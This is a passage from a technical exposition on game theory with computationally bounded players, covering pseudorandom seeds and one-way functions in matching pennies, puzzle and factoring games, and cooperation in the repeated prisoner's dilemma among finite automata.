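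This learner may need exponential time to list the secrets. If one-way functions don't exist, it can sample them instead. Consider the function that takes Bob's secret and all the other random bits and computes the messages that Eve sees. The learner needs a random input among those that produce the observed messages, but an ordinary inverter might return a very untypical one. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that if no function is one-way, a fast algorithm can sample almost uniformly from these inputs. The learner draws a number of secrets this way and checks whether they lead to the same predictions, using a second inverter to compare the distributions. This raises the number of rounds to the order of L/(δ²ε⁴), but every step is now fast.

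Player 1 plays a minmax strategy, which guarantees at least the value v of the stage game, while the learner watches. When the learner makes a prediction, Player 1 plays the best reply to it and then returns to the minmax strategy. With constant ε and δ, the learner finishes within a constant times the length of the seed. If the seed has o(n) bits, a vanishing fraction of n, this is less than n for large n. Player 1 gets some constant c more than v in the predicted round and at least v on average in the others, so it averages at least v + c/n per round. In matching pennies, if the learner is wrong at most 10 percent of the time, Player 1 wins an average of at least 0.8/n per round.

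Hubáček and colleagues state this result for games with no weakly dominant pure strategy, meaning that no single action is at least as good as every other action, whatever the opponent does. That condition is not quite sufficient. Suppose Player 2 may sit out any round of matching pennies, giving both players 0. No action is weakly dominant, but Player 2 can sit out every round without random bits, and Player 1 gains nothing by predicting this. The proof requires that the player with the short seed have no optimal pure strategy, which is also the condition in their result for players with unlimited computing power.

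With this correction, if almost one-way functions don't exist, then no computational equilibrium exists in which such a player uses only o(n) random bits. Almost one-way functions need to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, so assuming that they don't exist is stronger than assuming that one-way functions don't exist. The stronger assumption means that every function is easy to invert at all sufficiently large lengths. If one-way functions don't exist but almost one-way functions do, an inverter may work at infinitely many lengths and fail at infinitely many others.

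The matching-pennies proof only needs inverters that work at infinitely many lengths. Player 1 can then make a substantial gain for infinitely many n, and an equilibrium must rule out such gains for all large n. Naor and Rothblum's learner, however, uses two inverters, and the second inverts a function that contains the first inverter. If each worked only at infinitely many lengths, there might be no length at which both worked.

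### How much a fast player can win

Player 1's gain of c/n per round adds up to c over the whole game. In matching pennies, that total is about one point, whereas a player with unlimited computing power could win nearly every round against an opponent with a short seed. Hubáček and colleagues asked whether a fast player could at least win a constant amount per round if one-way functions did not exist. They left the question open even for matching pennies.

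The answer determines how much tolerance would make up for a lack of one-way functions. If a fast player can always win more than ε per round from opponents with short seeds, then no ε-equilibrium exists between two such players, because both would have to be winning at once. But if a fast player can win at most about 1/n per round, two players who tolerate giving up 0.01 per round could reach an approximate equilibrium with short seeds even if one-way functions don't exist. The proofs for players who react to the history do not rule this out.

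In the example with the 100-bit seed, Player 1 could predict hundreds of moves with confidence but uses only one of the predictions. Menuhin and Naor (2025) explain why in *Shuffling Cards When You Are of Very Little Brain*. The inverter is reliable for histories in which Player 1 has played the minmax strategy. Once Player 1 acts on a prediction, the later history depends on the inverter's output, and Player 2 may react to it. To predict again, Player 1 has to invert a new function that includes the first inverter, then another that includes the second, and so on. If inverting a function takes the square of the time needed to compute it, and the first function takes n steps, the tenth inverter takes n¹⁰²⁴ steps. With this method, Player 1 can therefore exploit some fixed number of rounds in polynomial time, but not a constant fraction of them.

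Menuhin and Naor ran into the same obstacle in a card game. A dealer with m bits of memory deals n different cards one at a time, and a guesser tries to name each card before seeing it. With unlimited computing power, the guesser can get at least n/(2m) cards right on average, or 500 out of a million if the dealer has 1,000 bits. If one-way functions exist, a dealer who stores only a short secret key can hold every fast guesser to about the natural logarithm of n, or 14 cards out of a million. The guesser would do as well against a properly shuffled deck. Menuhin and Naor could not prove that one-way functions are necessary for this. They still considered it an open question whether players with limited randomness can be exploited efficiently, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

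The problem disappears if Player 2 ignores the history, as players do in Budinich and Fortnow's model. Player 2's moves then have the same distribution whatever Player 1 does, so one inverter remains reliable for the entire game. Before each round, Player 1 can sample seeds that fit Player 2's moves so far and play the side that most of them produce next. This approximates the majority strategy without counting every seed that fits, and if almost one-way functions do not exist, Player 1 wins nearly every round. So a constant gain is possible against these opponents, although the printed proof does not establish it.

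Researchers call this kind of prediction universal extrapolation. The task is to take the output of any fast randomized program and sample the random bits that could have produced it. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the basic theorem, due to Impagliazzo and Levin, that this is possible at infinitely many lengths exactly when one-way functions do not exist. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) shows that without almost one-way functions, which it calls infinitely-often one-way functions, a fast algorithm can predict the next bits of any such output, except for a set of outputs whose total probability can be made smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Hirahara and Nanashima proved that if one-way functions do not exist, a learner can cope with sequences generated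 by arbitrary time-bounded processes.

All of these algorithms depend on the assumption that one-way functions do not exist, which few cryptographers would accept. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls this "seemingly implausible" and points out that universal extrapolation requires it, since anyone who could extrapolate efficiently from every such program could invert every function that is easy to compute.

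### Discounted games

Budinich and Fortnow also adapted the first half of the theorem to infinite games with a fixed discount factor d. The players play the output of a generator with an nᵃ-bit seed for the first n rounds. They then switch to fixed moves, as in the version with coin flips. Here n is the number of rounds before the switch rather than the length of the game.

A player who switches can gain in two ways. In the first n rounds, any gain must come from predicting the generator, and the same test as before shows that it is negligible. From then on, the opponent's moves are completely predictable, but exploiting them gains less than 2dⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The total gain is therefore below 1/nᵏ for every k and all large enough n. (The printed proof bounds the payoff in the first n rounds by 1/nᵏᐟ², which is too weak because it is larger than the 1/nᵏ allowed.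 With 1/nᵏ⁺¹ the proof works.)

The generator reduces the number of random bits from n, with real coin flips, to nᵃ. This reduction matters most for patient players. When d is close to 1, the number of rounds they must cover for a given tolerance is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − d), so raising d from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the number of rounds by about 100. With a = 1/2, the seed becomes only about 10 times as long.

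These formulas describe how the seed's length grows but don't give a safe length for a particular game. At d = 0.99, the players need 1,375 rounds to bring dⁿ below one in a million. The square root of 1,375 is about 37, and an ordinary computer can try all 2³⁷ of the 37-bit seeds. Real players would use a seed of at least 128 bits, the key length of standard ciphers, even for a short game.

### Hardness in place of random bits

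Players with n random bits each don't need one-way functions at all, since they can simply flip coins.

| Random bits per player | One-way functions exist | One-way functions do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| n | Exact equilibrium | Exact equilibrium |
| nᵃ, with a < 1 | Computational equilibrium | No computational equilibrium |

So fast players do not need cryptography to be in equilibrium in zero-sum games. They need to be unpredictable, either by using random bits or by using a generator whose output is hard to predict. Computational hardness can substitute for the random bits they lack, but it is weaker protection because it works only against opponents with limited computing time and rests on an unproved conjecture.

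If somebody discovered a fast way to invert every function that is easy to compute, players who flip a coin in every round could carry on as before. But players who use the output of a generator ignore the history, so a fast opponent could repeatedly sample their seeds and win almost every round.

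## Unequal computing power

The equivalence theorem places the same limit on both players' computing power, but a player with a short seed only needs the opponent's to be limited. Suppose Player 2 stretches 1,000 random bits into a million moves. If Player 1 has unlimited time, the majority strategy wins at least 999,000 of the million points, one for each random bit Player 2 lacks. No generator can prevent this, because Player 1 can check every possible seed. Unlimited time wouldn't help Player 2, because it wouldn't increase the number of seeds.

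### Saving random bits by working longer

Budinich and Fortnow prove that a seed of M·log₂ n bits is enough against an opponent with a fixed time limit, although its nᴹ possible values are too few against an opponent who may use any polynomial amount of time. In their theorem, Player 1 has nᵃ random bits and may use circuits with at most nᵏ gates, for some fixed k. Player 2 has only M·log₂ n random bits but may use circuits of any polynomial size. If M is large enough compared with k, the game has an ε-equilibrium for every constant ε > 0 and all large n. Doubling the number of rounds adds only M bits to Player 2's seed.

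The two players need different generators. Player 1's opponent may be able to compute for longer than Player 1 can, so Player 1 uses the cryptographic generator from the equivalence theorem, which runs in a fixed polynomial time but fools opponents of every polynomial size. The only condition is that k is large enough for Player 1 to run it.

Player 2 uses a generator that complexity theorists developed to remove randomness from algorithms. It only has to fool circuits up to a given size, and it may take longer to run than those circuits do. For circuits of size n, it stretches a seed of C·log₂ n random bits, for some constant C, in time polynomial in n, and no such circuit can distinguish its output from random bits with an advantage greater than 1/n. Replacing n with nᵏ gives a generator that fools circuits of size nᵏ, with a seed of Ck·log₂ n bits and a running time of about n^(Ck). The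 theorem therefore requires M to be greater than Ck.

The seed can be this short because the generator can depend on the exponent k. For every k there is a generator that fools circuits of size nᵏ, and a larger k requires a longer seed. A single cryptographic generator, by contrast, works for every k. If Player 1 could take about n^(M + Ck) steps, it could compute the moves for every possible seed and use the majority strategy.

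The proof is otherwise the same as before. If a strategy gained Player 1 more than ε, it would give a test of about nᵏ gates that distinguishes Player 2's moves from random bits, and a profitable strategy for Player 2 would break the cryptographic generator. But the result is weaker than a computational equilibrium, because Player 1's possible gain is not negligible. Player 1's circuit can store the moves for one of the nᴹ seeds and flip coins unless Player 2's first moves match them. They match with probability at least 1/nᴹ, which is noticeable.

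Besides one-way functions, the theorem assumes a circuit lower bound. For some constant c > 0, there is a problem that a program can solve in time 2^(O(l)) on inputs of length l, but that no circuit with fewer than 2^(cl) gates can solve. Impagliazzo and Wigderson, building on work by Nisan and Wigderson, showed that the short-seed generators exist exactly when such a problem does. Their generator evaluates a hard problem on many overlapping parts of the seed and outputs the answers. This takes time exponential in the length of the seed, but the seed has only O(log n) bits, so the time is polynomial in n. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) does not contradict this assumption, because programs with exponential time can also solve problems that appear to be much harder than satisfiability.

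The theorem doesn't need the lower bound if Player 2 may be any circuit of polynomial size. Suppose a table of n-move sequences is chosen at random. The chance that a particular circuit of size nᵏ can distinguish the table's entries from random bits with an advantage of more than 1/n shrinks exponentially as the table gets longer. There are only about 2^(nᵏ·log n) such circuits, so if the table has n^(k + 3) entries, there is a good chance that none of them can do this. A table with this property must therefore exist, and it can be built into Player 2's circuit. The lower bound is needed if Player 2 has to be an ordinary program, because the program must compute the sequences itself.

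### A game in which more time always wins

Hardness can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose two players each name an integer and the larger one wins. This game has no equilibrium, because a player can always switch to a larger integer. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) presents a version for polynomial-time players, who solve puzzles instead of naming integers.

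For each n, chance draws about log₂ n random strings, of lengths log₂ n, 2·log₂ n, 3·log₂ n and so on up to (log₂ n)². Both players see the result of applying a one-way function f to each string. For each result, a player tries to find a string that f maps to it. Whoever succeeds more often wins 1 point from the other, and a tie gives both 0. In another version, each player draws the strings and sends the results to the other to invert.

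When n = 1,024, there are ten puzzles, whose hidden strings are 10, 20 and so on up to 100 bits long. A player can solve any of them by trying every string, which takes about a thousand attempts for the first, a million for the second and a billion for the third. In general, puzzle i takes about nⁱ attempts. If there were no faster method, a player who solves the first i puzzles would lose to a player who works about n times as long and solves one more.

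The proof has to allow for methods faster than trying every string. Suppose two strategies form an equilibrium and both run in time nʳ. If f is secure enough, each player has at most a tiny chance of solving any puzzle from number 60r onwards, so neither is likely to solve more than 60r puzzles. Since the game is zero-sum, at least one player has an expected payoff of 0 or less. That player can switch to trying every string for the first 60r + 1 puzzles. This takes time about n^(60r + 2), which is still polynomial, and wins almost every time. The gain is close to 1, so the game has no ε-equilibrium between polynomial-time players for any ε below 1.

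(The printed proof says that the same argument also covers larger values of ε. This can't be right, because if both players solve nothing, each gets 0 and can gain at most 1 by switching. Multiplying all the payoffs by a constant gives a game that works for any chosen ε.)

The factor of 60 comes from the assumption about f. Halpern and colleagues assume that any algorithm that runs for at most 2^(k/30) steps inverts f on a random k-bit string with probability less than 2^(−k/10). An ordinary one-way function would not be enough, because it only has to resist algorithms whose running time is polynomial in k. Here k is at most (log₂ n)², so an algorithm that takes n steps can run for far longer than polynomial time in k.

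Progress in algorithms also threatens this assumption more than it threatens the existence of one-way functions. If the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis runs as fast as Computational Complexity reports, it can invert any function whose circuit size grows linearly with input length, and for long inputs it takes fewer than 2^(k/30) steps. The circuits for f must therefore grow faster than linearly to meet the assumption.

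A fixed time limit does not always restore equilibrium. In another game by Halpern and colleagues, each player may take at most T steps. The players play one round of matching pennies and then print as many characters as they can. Whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Generating a random bit takes at least one step, so a player who randomizes can do better by choosing the best reply in advance and printing an extra character. But a player who does not randomize loses at matching pennies to an opponent who knows the strategy. This game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, and the argument does not use one-way functions.

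*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that a game can also lack an equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs instead of being limited. If randomizing reduces a player's payoff more than playing a fixed move does, players may want to avoid it even in a game where equilibrium requires it. If randomizing carries no extra penalty, every finite game of this kind with computable payoffs has an equilibrium. *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2019) proves that every game of the kind it studies has an ε-equilibrium if players may use arbitrary programs with no time limit. In the puzzle game, both players would then solve every puzzle.

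### One puzzle that nobody can solve

The arms race depends on puzzles of graded difficulty. Suppose instead that both players receive f(x) for a single random x of n bits, and if only one finds a solution, that player wins 1 point from the other. Players with unlimited time would both find a solution, but polynomial-time players have only a negligible chance of finding one, so it is a computational equilibrium for both to answer at random.

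In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen use a similar game in which the players have different tasks. Player 1 chooses an n-bit string x and sends f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. Player 2 replies with a string z, winning 1 point from Player 1 if z = x and losing 1 otherwise. With unlimited time, Player 2 always wins. If Player 2 has only polynomial time, both players choosing their strings at random is a computational equilibrium, and Player 2 almost always loses. Extra time would help only Player 2, since Player 1 has nothing to compute except f(x).

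Even a slow Player 2 can gain a little by testing some candidates for x before replying. If x has 128 bits, a billion guesses have a chance of about 2⁻⁹⁸ of finding it. The definition of a computational equilibrium allows such small gains, which is reasonable only if the stakes are limited. For a prize of 2⁹⁸ points, the guesses would be worth about 1 point on average. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that even an ε-equilibrium can fail in such a game if the prize is large enough. They propose a "pseudo-Nash equilibrium", which compares the average payoffs of two strategies over polynomially many plays. A deviation counts as an improvement only if its average is higher noticeably more often than it is lower, so an enormous prize that a player almost never wins makes no difference.

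Hardness also makes subgame-perfect equilibrium difficult to apply. For every message f(x), there is a small program with the answer x built in, but f is hard to invert, so no single fast strategy is best after every message. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, threat-free Nash equilibrium, that is meant to still rule out empty threats. In one example, they change the payoffs so that both players get 2 if both send the message 0, and both lose 2 if only one of them does. If both choose at random among the other messages, neither can gain much by switching alone. But Player 1 would do better to send 0, because Player 2 would then want to answer with 0. Threat-free Nash equilibrium rules out Player 2's threat to answer with a different message.

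### Making players pay for their time

In the factoring game, Alice sends Bob an integer and Bob tries to factor it. Traditional game theory predicts that Bob will win, since every integer has a factorization and he can eventually find it. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) get a more realistic answer by letting the players compute for as long as they like but shrinking their payoffs with every step. Before discounting, the winner receives 2 and the loser 1.

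Let Alice's discount factor per step be 1 − 1/N and Bob's 1 − 1/Nᶜ. The value of Alice's payoff then falls to about 37 percent of its undiscounted value after N steps, while Bob's takes Nᶜ steps to fall as far. A lower rate of discounting can represent either more patience or a faster computer. If two players are equally impatient in real time but one has a computer a million times as fast, that player discounts each step about a million times less.

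Suppose Alice sends a random number with about N/log N bits. Choosing it takes her almost no time. If factoring such a number takes Bob much longer than Nᶜ steps, his prize will have lost almost all its value by the time he wins it, so he does better to give up at once and take 1. This is an equilibrium in the limit as N grows, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to any fixed alternative strategy. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that if factoring is hard on average, Alice can get 2 in some equilibrium. If factoring is easy and c is large enough, every equilibrium gives Bob 2 and Alice 1.

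When factoring is hard, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins. Alice sends the number 2, and Bob's strategy is to factor any number by brute force. Alice can't gain by sending a harder number, because Bob would still factor it eventually. But taking that long would ruin Bob's own payoff, so his threat is empty. Since Alice moves first, Fortnow and Santhanam expect her to choose the equilibrium that is better for her.

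Alice's advantage also depends on limiting the size of Bob's program. If Bob can choose a new program for each N, he can use one that contains a table of the factors of every number Alice might send. Looking up the answer takes only about N steps, which reduces Bob's payoff only slightly if he discounts time much less than Alice does. But the table is exponentially large. If Bob's program is limited to polynomial size, Alice can win again, provided that polynomial-size circuits cannot factor a substantial fraction of such numbers.

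The game in which the larger integer wins also has equilibria when players discount time. If the winner gets 100 points and a tie gives each player 50, then in one equilibrium both players spend so long writing down huge numbers that their payoffs shrink to 0. If one player discounts time much less than the other, there are also equilibria in which that player wins.

### When differences in power help

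*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) shows that two players may find an equilibrium more easily if their computing power differs slightly. In the model, each player chooses in advance an infinite sequence of moves that must eventually repeat with a given period. The length of the period represents the player's computing power. Players cannot react to each other's moves, and each receives the long-run average of their payoffs.

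Suppose both players in matching pennies play sequences with the same period. At least one of them wins no more than half of the rounds. That player could switch to the sequence that beats the opponent's in every round, since it has the same period. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the switch raises that player's average payoff per round by at least 1/2, however long the period.

If one period is 2 and the other 3, this is no longer possible. If Player 1 repeats heads-tails while Player 2 repeats heads-tails-tails, each move in Player 1's pattern meets each move in Player 2's exactly once over six rounds, as if Player 2 were choosing tails with probability 2/3. Player 1 wins half of the rounds and could win at most 2/3 by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6. With longer periods, the players can match the equilibrium frequencies more closely, and the possible gain shrinks towards 0.

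Li and Deng consider players whose periods grow without limit while the relative difference between them vanishes. They prove that such players can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their periods differ at all sufficiently large stages. For arbitrary growing periods, this holds if and only if the greatest common divisor of the periods becomes vanishingly small compared with both of them. A large difference in power therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium. For example, a player whose period is exactly twice the opponent's can repeat a winning sequence of the shorter length twice.

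The result also requires players to use their full period. If they may choose a shorter one, then in matching pennies some player can always increase their share of rounds won by at least 1/3, whatever the maximum periods are. If the player with the longer period wins less than 2/3 of the rounds, that player can switch to the opponent's period and win them all. Otherwise, the opponent wins at most 1/3 of the rounds and can reverse every move to win at least 2/3.

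Li and Deng interpret a failure to reach equilibrium as trade because the players keep adjusting their strategies, but their model contains no buying or selling. They also leave out randomness, arguing that AI agents are deterministic in practice because they usually use pseudorandom numbers with a fixed seed. This is justified if the opponent knows the seed. But if each player draws a secret seed, the opponent cannot choose a sequence that beats the player's moves in every round, even when the two players' periods are equal.

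### Why the same assumption has opposite effects

When any polynomial running time is allowed, a player can always switch to a strategy that runs longer, so an equilibrium can exist only if extra time eventually stops increasing the player's payoff. The effect of a hardness assumption depends on whether it stops extra time from helping.

If one-way functions exist, then in matching pennies with seeds of nᵃ bits, no polynomial amount of time gives a player more than a negligible gain against a pseudorandom opponent. In the game with graded puzzles, the puzzles are hard enough that a player who runs in time nʳ leaves some unsolved, but the hidden strings are short enough that a player who runs for somewhat longer can solve more of them.

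If P equalled NP, players could solve all the puzzles in polynomial time, and the results would be reversed:

| Game between polynomial-time players | If P = NP | If exponentially secure one-way functions exist |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies with seeds of nᵃ bits, a < 1 | No computational equilibrium | Both play pseudorandomly |
| One puzzle with an n-bit solution | Both solve it | Both answer at random |
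| Graded puzzles | Both solve all of them | No equilibrium |

Matching pennies itself becomes an arms race if both players' seeds have only M·log₂ n bits. Whatever strategies the players choose, either one could switch to a slower strategy that tries all of the other's possible seeds and wins nearly every round, and no hardness assumption can prevent this.

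## Two-player cooperation without hardness assumptions

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can cooperate in equilibrium whether or not one-way functions exist. Suppose they play forever with discount factor d and both follow a trigger strategy that punishes any defection by defecting in every later round. If both keep cooperating, each gets a total of 3. A player who defects in the first round gets 4 in that round and at most 1 in every later round, for a total of at most

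4(1 − d) + d.

This is no more than 3 exactly when d ≥ 1/3. Defecting later doesn't help, because the comparison is the same but multiplied by a power of d.

The players do not have to be very patient. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) points out that d can also be interpreted as the probability that the game continues for another round, which naturally suits machines that may break down at any time. At d = 1/3, such a game would last only 1.5 rounds on average.

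The trigger strategy uses no random bits and no secrets. Both players could publish their programs, and even an opponent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by defecting. Predictability helps here, unlike in matching pennies, because a player who foresees the opponent's response has no reason to defect. The threat is also credible, since neither player can gain by cooperating alone once both are defecting. The two trigger strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

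The equivalence theorem thus has no counterpart in this game. Players with no random bits always have at least one equilibrium, in which both always defect, and if d is at least 1/3 they also have a cooperative one.

### Finding an equilibrium quickly

Fast players must also be able to find an equilibrium. This is presumably intractable in general for a game played only once, even with two players, but repetition makes it easier. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) uses the folk theorem to give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an equilibrium for any infinitely repeated two-player game in which players care about their long-run average payoff.

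Applying the folk theorem requires finding each player's punishment level. To find Player 1's, one can suppose that Player 2 wants only to minimize Player 1's payoff. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) explains that this gives a two-player zero-sum game, which is easy to solve. After finding Player 2's level in the same way, one looks for a repeating cycle of moves that gives both players at least their punishment levels on average. Permanent punishment is enough to enforce the cycle, because the gain from deviating in a single round does not change a player's long-run average payoff.

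In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players could repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate twice and then Player 1 alone defects. Player 1 averages 10/3 and Player 2 averages 2, and either would get at most 1 after deviating. Player 2's program only needs to track its place in the cycle and whether Player 1 has deviated.

Neither the algorithm nor the equilibrium depends on a hardness assumption, so both would remain valid even if P = NP. The players may still need random bits when the punishment has to be random. Borgs and colleagues show that computing the punishment level is NP-hard with three or more players.

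### How small a gain the players ignore

If the players know that the game ends after round n, they cannot cooperate in an exact equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, but two trigger strategies form a 1/n-equilibrium. Over 1,000 rounds, defecting in the last one raises a player's total only from 3,000 to 3,001, and defecting earlier would lose the player 2 points in each later round.

Roy Radner used this observation to show that the players can come close to full cooperation if each strategy only has to be almost the best reply to the other, as Rubinstein (1986) recounts in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. But a gain of 1/n is noticeable, so the trigger strategies do not form a computational equilibrium.

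A longer seed cannot reduce the gain from deviating in the prisoner's dilemma, because that gain comes from knowing which round is last, and both players know this. In matching pennies, the remaining gain comes from guessing a secret, so the players can make it as small as they like by lengthening the seed.

However, they can make the gain negligible by randomizing when cooperation ends. Suppose they cooperate until m rounds remain. In each of the last m rounds, a player who has seen no defection cooperates with probability 1/√3, or about 58 percent, and otherwise defects. After any defection, both defect until the end.

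In this closing phase, a player can defect now or wait one more round. Defecting now gains 1 in the current round, whatever the other player does. It loses 3 in the next round if the other player would have cooperated in both rounds, since the defector then gets 1 instead of 4. The probability of this is 1/√3 × 1/√3 = 1/3, so the expected loss is also 1, and the player has no reason to prefer one round over another. Before the closing phase, waiting is strictly better.

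The only mistake that loses points is cooperating in the last round, and the players are unlikely to get that far without a defection. With n = 1,000 and m = 20, they cooperate for at least 980 rounds, and neither can add even a billionth of a point to their expected total by switching strategies, however much computing power they have. If m grows like (log₂ n)², the possible gain is negligible and the closing phase's share of the game tends to zero. The strategies then form a computational equilibrium in which both players' average payoffs approach 3. They need only enough random bits to approximate the probability 1/√3 very closely, which is a small number, and no one-way functions.

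The size of ε therefore determines how much cooperation is possible:

| Gain the players ignore, per round | Cooperation in the n-round prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| A suitable negligible amount | All but a vanishing share of the rounds |
| 1/n | Every round |

These are averages over the whole game, calculated before it starts. A player who reaches the last round with cooperation intact can still gain a full point by defecting. Players who reconsider then would defect, and if they expect each other to reconsider, cooperation unravels from the last round backward, as before.

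### Players who cannot count the rounds

An older explanation keeps the equilibrium exact but limits the players' memory. It models each player as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. The automaton plays a fixed action in each state, and its next state depends on its current state and the other player's action. The trigger strategy needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Tit-for-tat also needs two states. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

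An automaton needs n states to cooperate for n − 1 rounds and then defect. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state by round n if the other player keeps cooperating, and from then on it repeats its earlier cooperation. If both players have at least two but fewer than n states, a pair of trigger strategies is an exact equilibrium, because neither player can carry out the only profitable deviation. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* presents the same example with tit-for-tat.

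Limiting one player is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose Player 1 may use at most n − 2 states and Player 2 has no limit. Player 1 uses the trigger strategy, and Player 2 does the same but defects in the last round. Player 1 would gain by defecting first, in round n − 1, but that takes n − 1 states. Defecting a round earlier would only break even. Over 1,000 rounds, Player 1 averages 2.997 and Player 2 averages 3.001.

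Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is possible even if both players have enough states to count the rounds. His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the size bounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds n is large enough and both players' limits lie between n^(1/k) and nᵏ states, there is an equilibrium, with randomization over automata, in which their average payoffs are within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 10, for example, each player can have up to n¹⁰ states, and both still average about 2.9 or more.

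Such players could easily count to n if they had nothing else to remember. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) therefore made them fill their memories, using what Yue and Mengrui call the business card game in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. The players start by exchanging random sequences of moves, their "business cards". They then cooperate for a while, prove that they still remember the cards, and repeat the process. If a player gets a card wrong, the other defects for the rest of the game.

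An automaton can remember a card only by being in a different state for each possible card. Suppose there are 1,024 possible cards and the players repeat a cycle of 50 rounds. Remembering the card and the place in the cycle takes about 51,000 states, while remembering the card and counting 1,000 rounds would take about a million. A player limited to 100,000 states can therefore cooperate but cannot also keep track of when the game ends.

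Neyman gives a general theorem that limits the size of only the smaller automaton. The limit must grow with n, but more slowly than any exponential function of n. In the prisoner's dilemma, equilibria can then approximate any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating and that give each at least 1. In other games, the theorem guarantees this only for payoffs that give the player with the larger automaton at least the pure punishment level. A player with few states cannot store a fresh random move for every round, and so may be unable to punish unpredictably. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, the full range of folk-theorem payoffs becomes possible if both players also have at least n states.

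If both limits are large enough exponentials in n, they no longer restrict the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, an automaton with 2ⁿ − 1 states can store a separate response to every sequence of moves the other player might make, and the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

An automaton with s bits of memory can have 2ˢ states, so Neyman's upper limit means that at least one player's memory, measured in bits, must be a vanishing fraction of the number of rounds. This result does not depend on whether any functions are hard to invert, because the model does not limit computing time. An automaton may move between states by a rule that no real computer could evaluate quickly. A limit on computing time, by contrast, does not stop players from counting rounds. An ordinary program can count a million rounds with 20 bits, and a polynomial-time player may store the entire history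 of play.

Megiddo and Wigderson (1986) replaced automata with Turing machines, a model of general computer programs, and limited the number of states. As *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* reports, they obtained cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma under a certain hypothesis. A Turing machine can keep a count in its external memory, so it doesn't need n states to count to n, but it still has to compute the number at which to defect. A short program can produce 2 to the power of a million, but most numbers of that length require a long program. Lacôte (2005) gave a condition for cooperation in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

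These models are not very realistic for computers, which have far more memory than counting requires. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* also criticizes the automata approach for producing cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes all its power. Such cooperation collapses under noise. In the business card game, a player who misread one move would remember the wrong card and trigger permanent punishment.

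### When memory has a price

Limited memory can also destroy cooperation. Rubinstein studied the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma between finite automata of any size. Each automaton's owner wants the highest average payoff and, among strategies with the same payoff, prefers the one with the fewest states. This is equivalent to subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff for each state.

A pair of trigger strategies is then no longer an equilibrium. While both players cooperate, neither uses the punishing state, so either can drop it to have one fewer state. But a player who has dropped it will cooperate whatever happens, so the other player can defect every time.

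Rubinstein requires that neither player want to change automata at any stage of the game. Under this condition, a threat can survive only if the player also uses the punishing states in the normal course of play. The players then either always defect, for 1 each, or take turns at being the lone defector in some proportion. Their average payoffs add up to 4 in the second case, so they can get 2 each, but never 3 each. (Halpern and colleagues cite Rubinstein's paper along with Neyman's for the result that limited players can cooperate in the finitely repeated game. Rubinstein in fact studied the infinite game and reached the opposite conclusion.)

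This result depends on how the model treats memory costs and randomization. Hernández and Solan proved in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014) that if memory is costly and players can randomize over automata, every payoff allowed by the folk theorem is again possible.

### One coin for the whole game

In some games, players can cooperate until nearly the end in an exact equilibrium, with no limits on memory or computing time. The n-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow this because the players have nothing left to lose in the last round. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which they do. They add two actions to matching pennies, one for cooperating and one for punishing:

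| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | −3, 6 | −3, 6 | −3, −3 |
| Player 1: heads | 6, −3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Player 1: tails | 6, −3 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −3, −3 |
| Player 1: punish | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −4, −4 |

In the only equilibrium of this stage game, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each gets an expected payoff of 0. The punishment level is −3, because a player whose opponent chooses "punish" can get at most −3.

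In the n-round game, both players cooperate for n − 1 rounds and flip a coin in the last. If one deviates before the last round, the other punishes until the end. A player who deviates in round n − 1 only breaks even, gaining 3 in that round (6 instead of 3) and losing 3 in the last (−3 instead of an expected 0). Deviating earlier is worse, because the player loses another 6 for each additional round of cooperation given up. In the last round the players are in a stage-game equilibrium, so neither can gain by deviating then.

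Each player thus needs only one random bit, however long the game lasts. The average payoff is 3(n − 1)/n, which is close to the payoff from full cooperation. The equilibrium is exact and holds against opponents with unlimited computing power.

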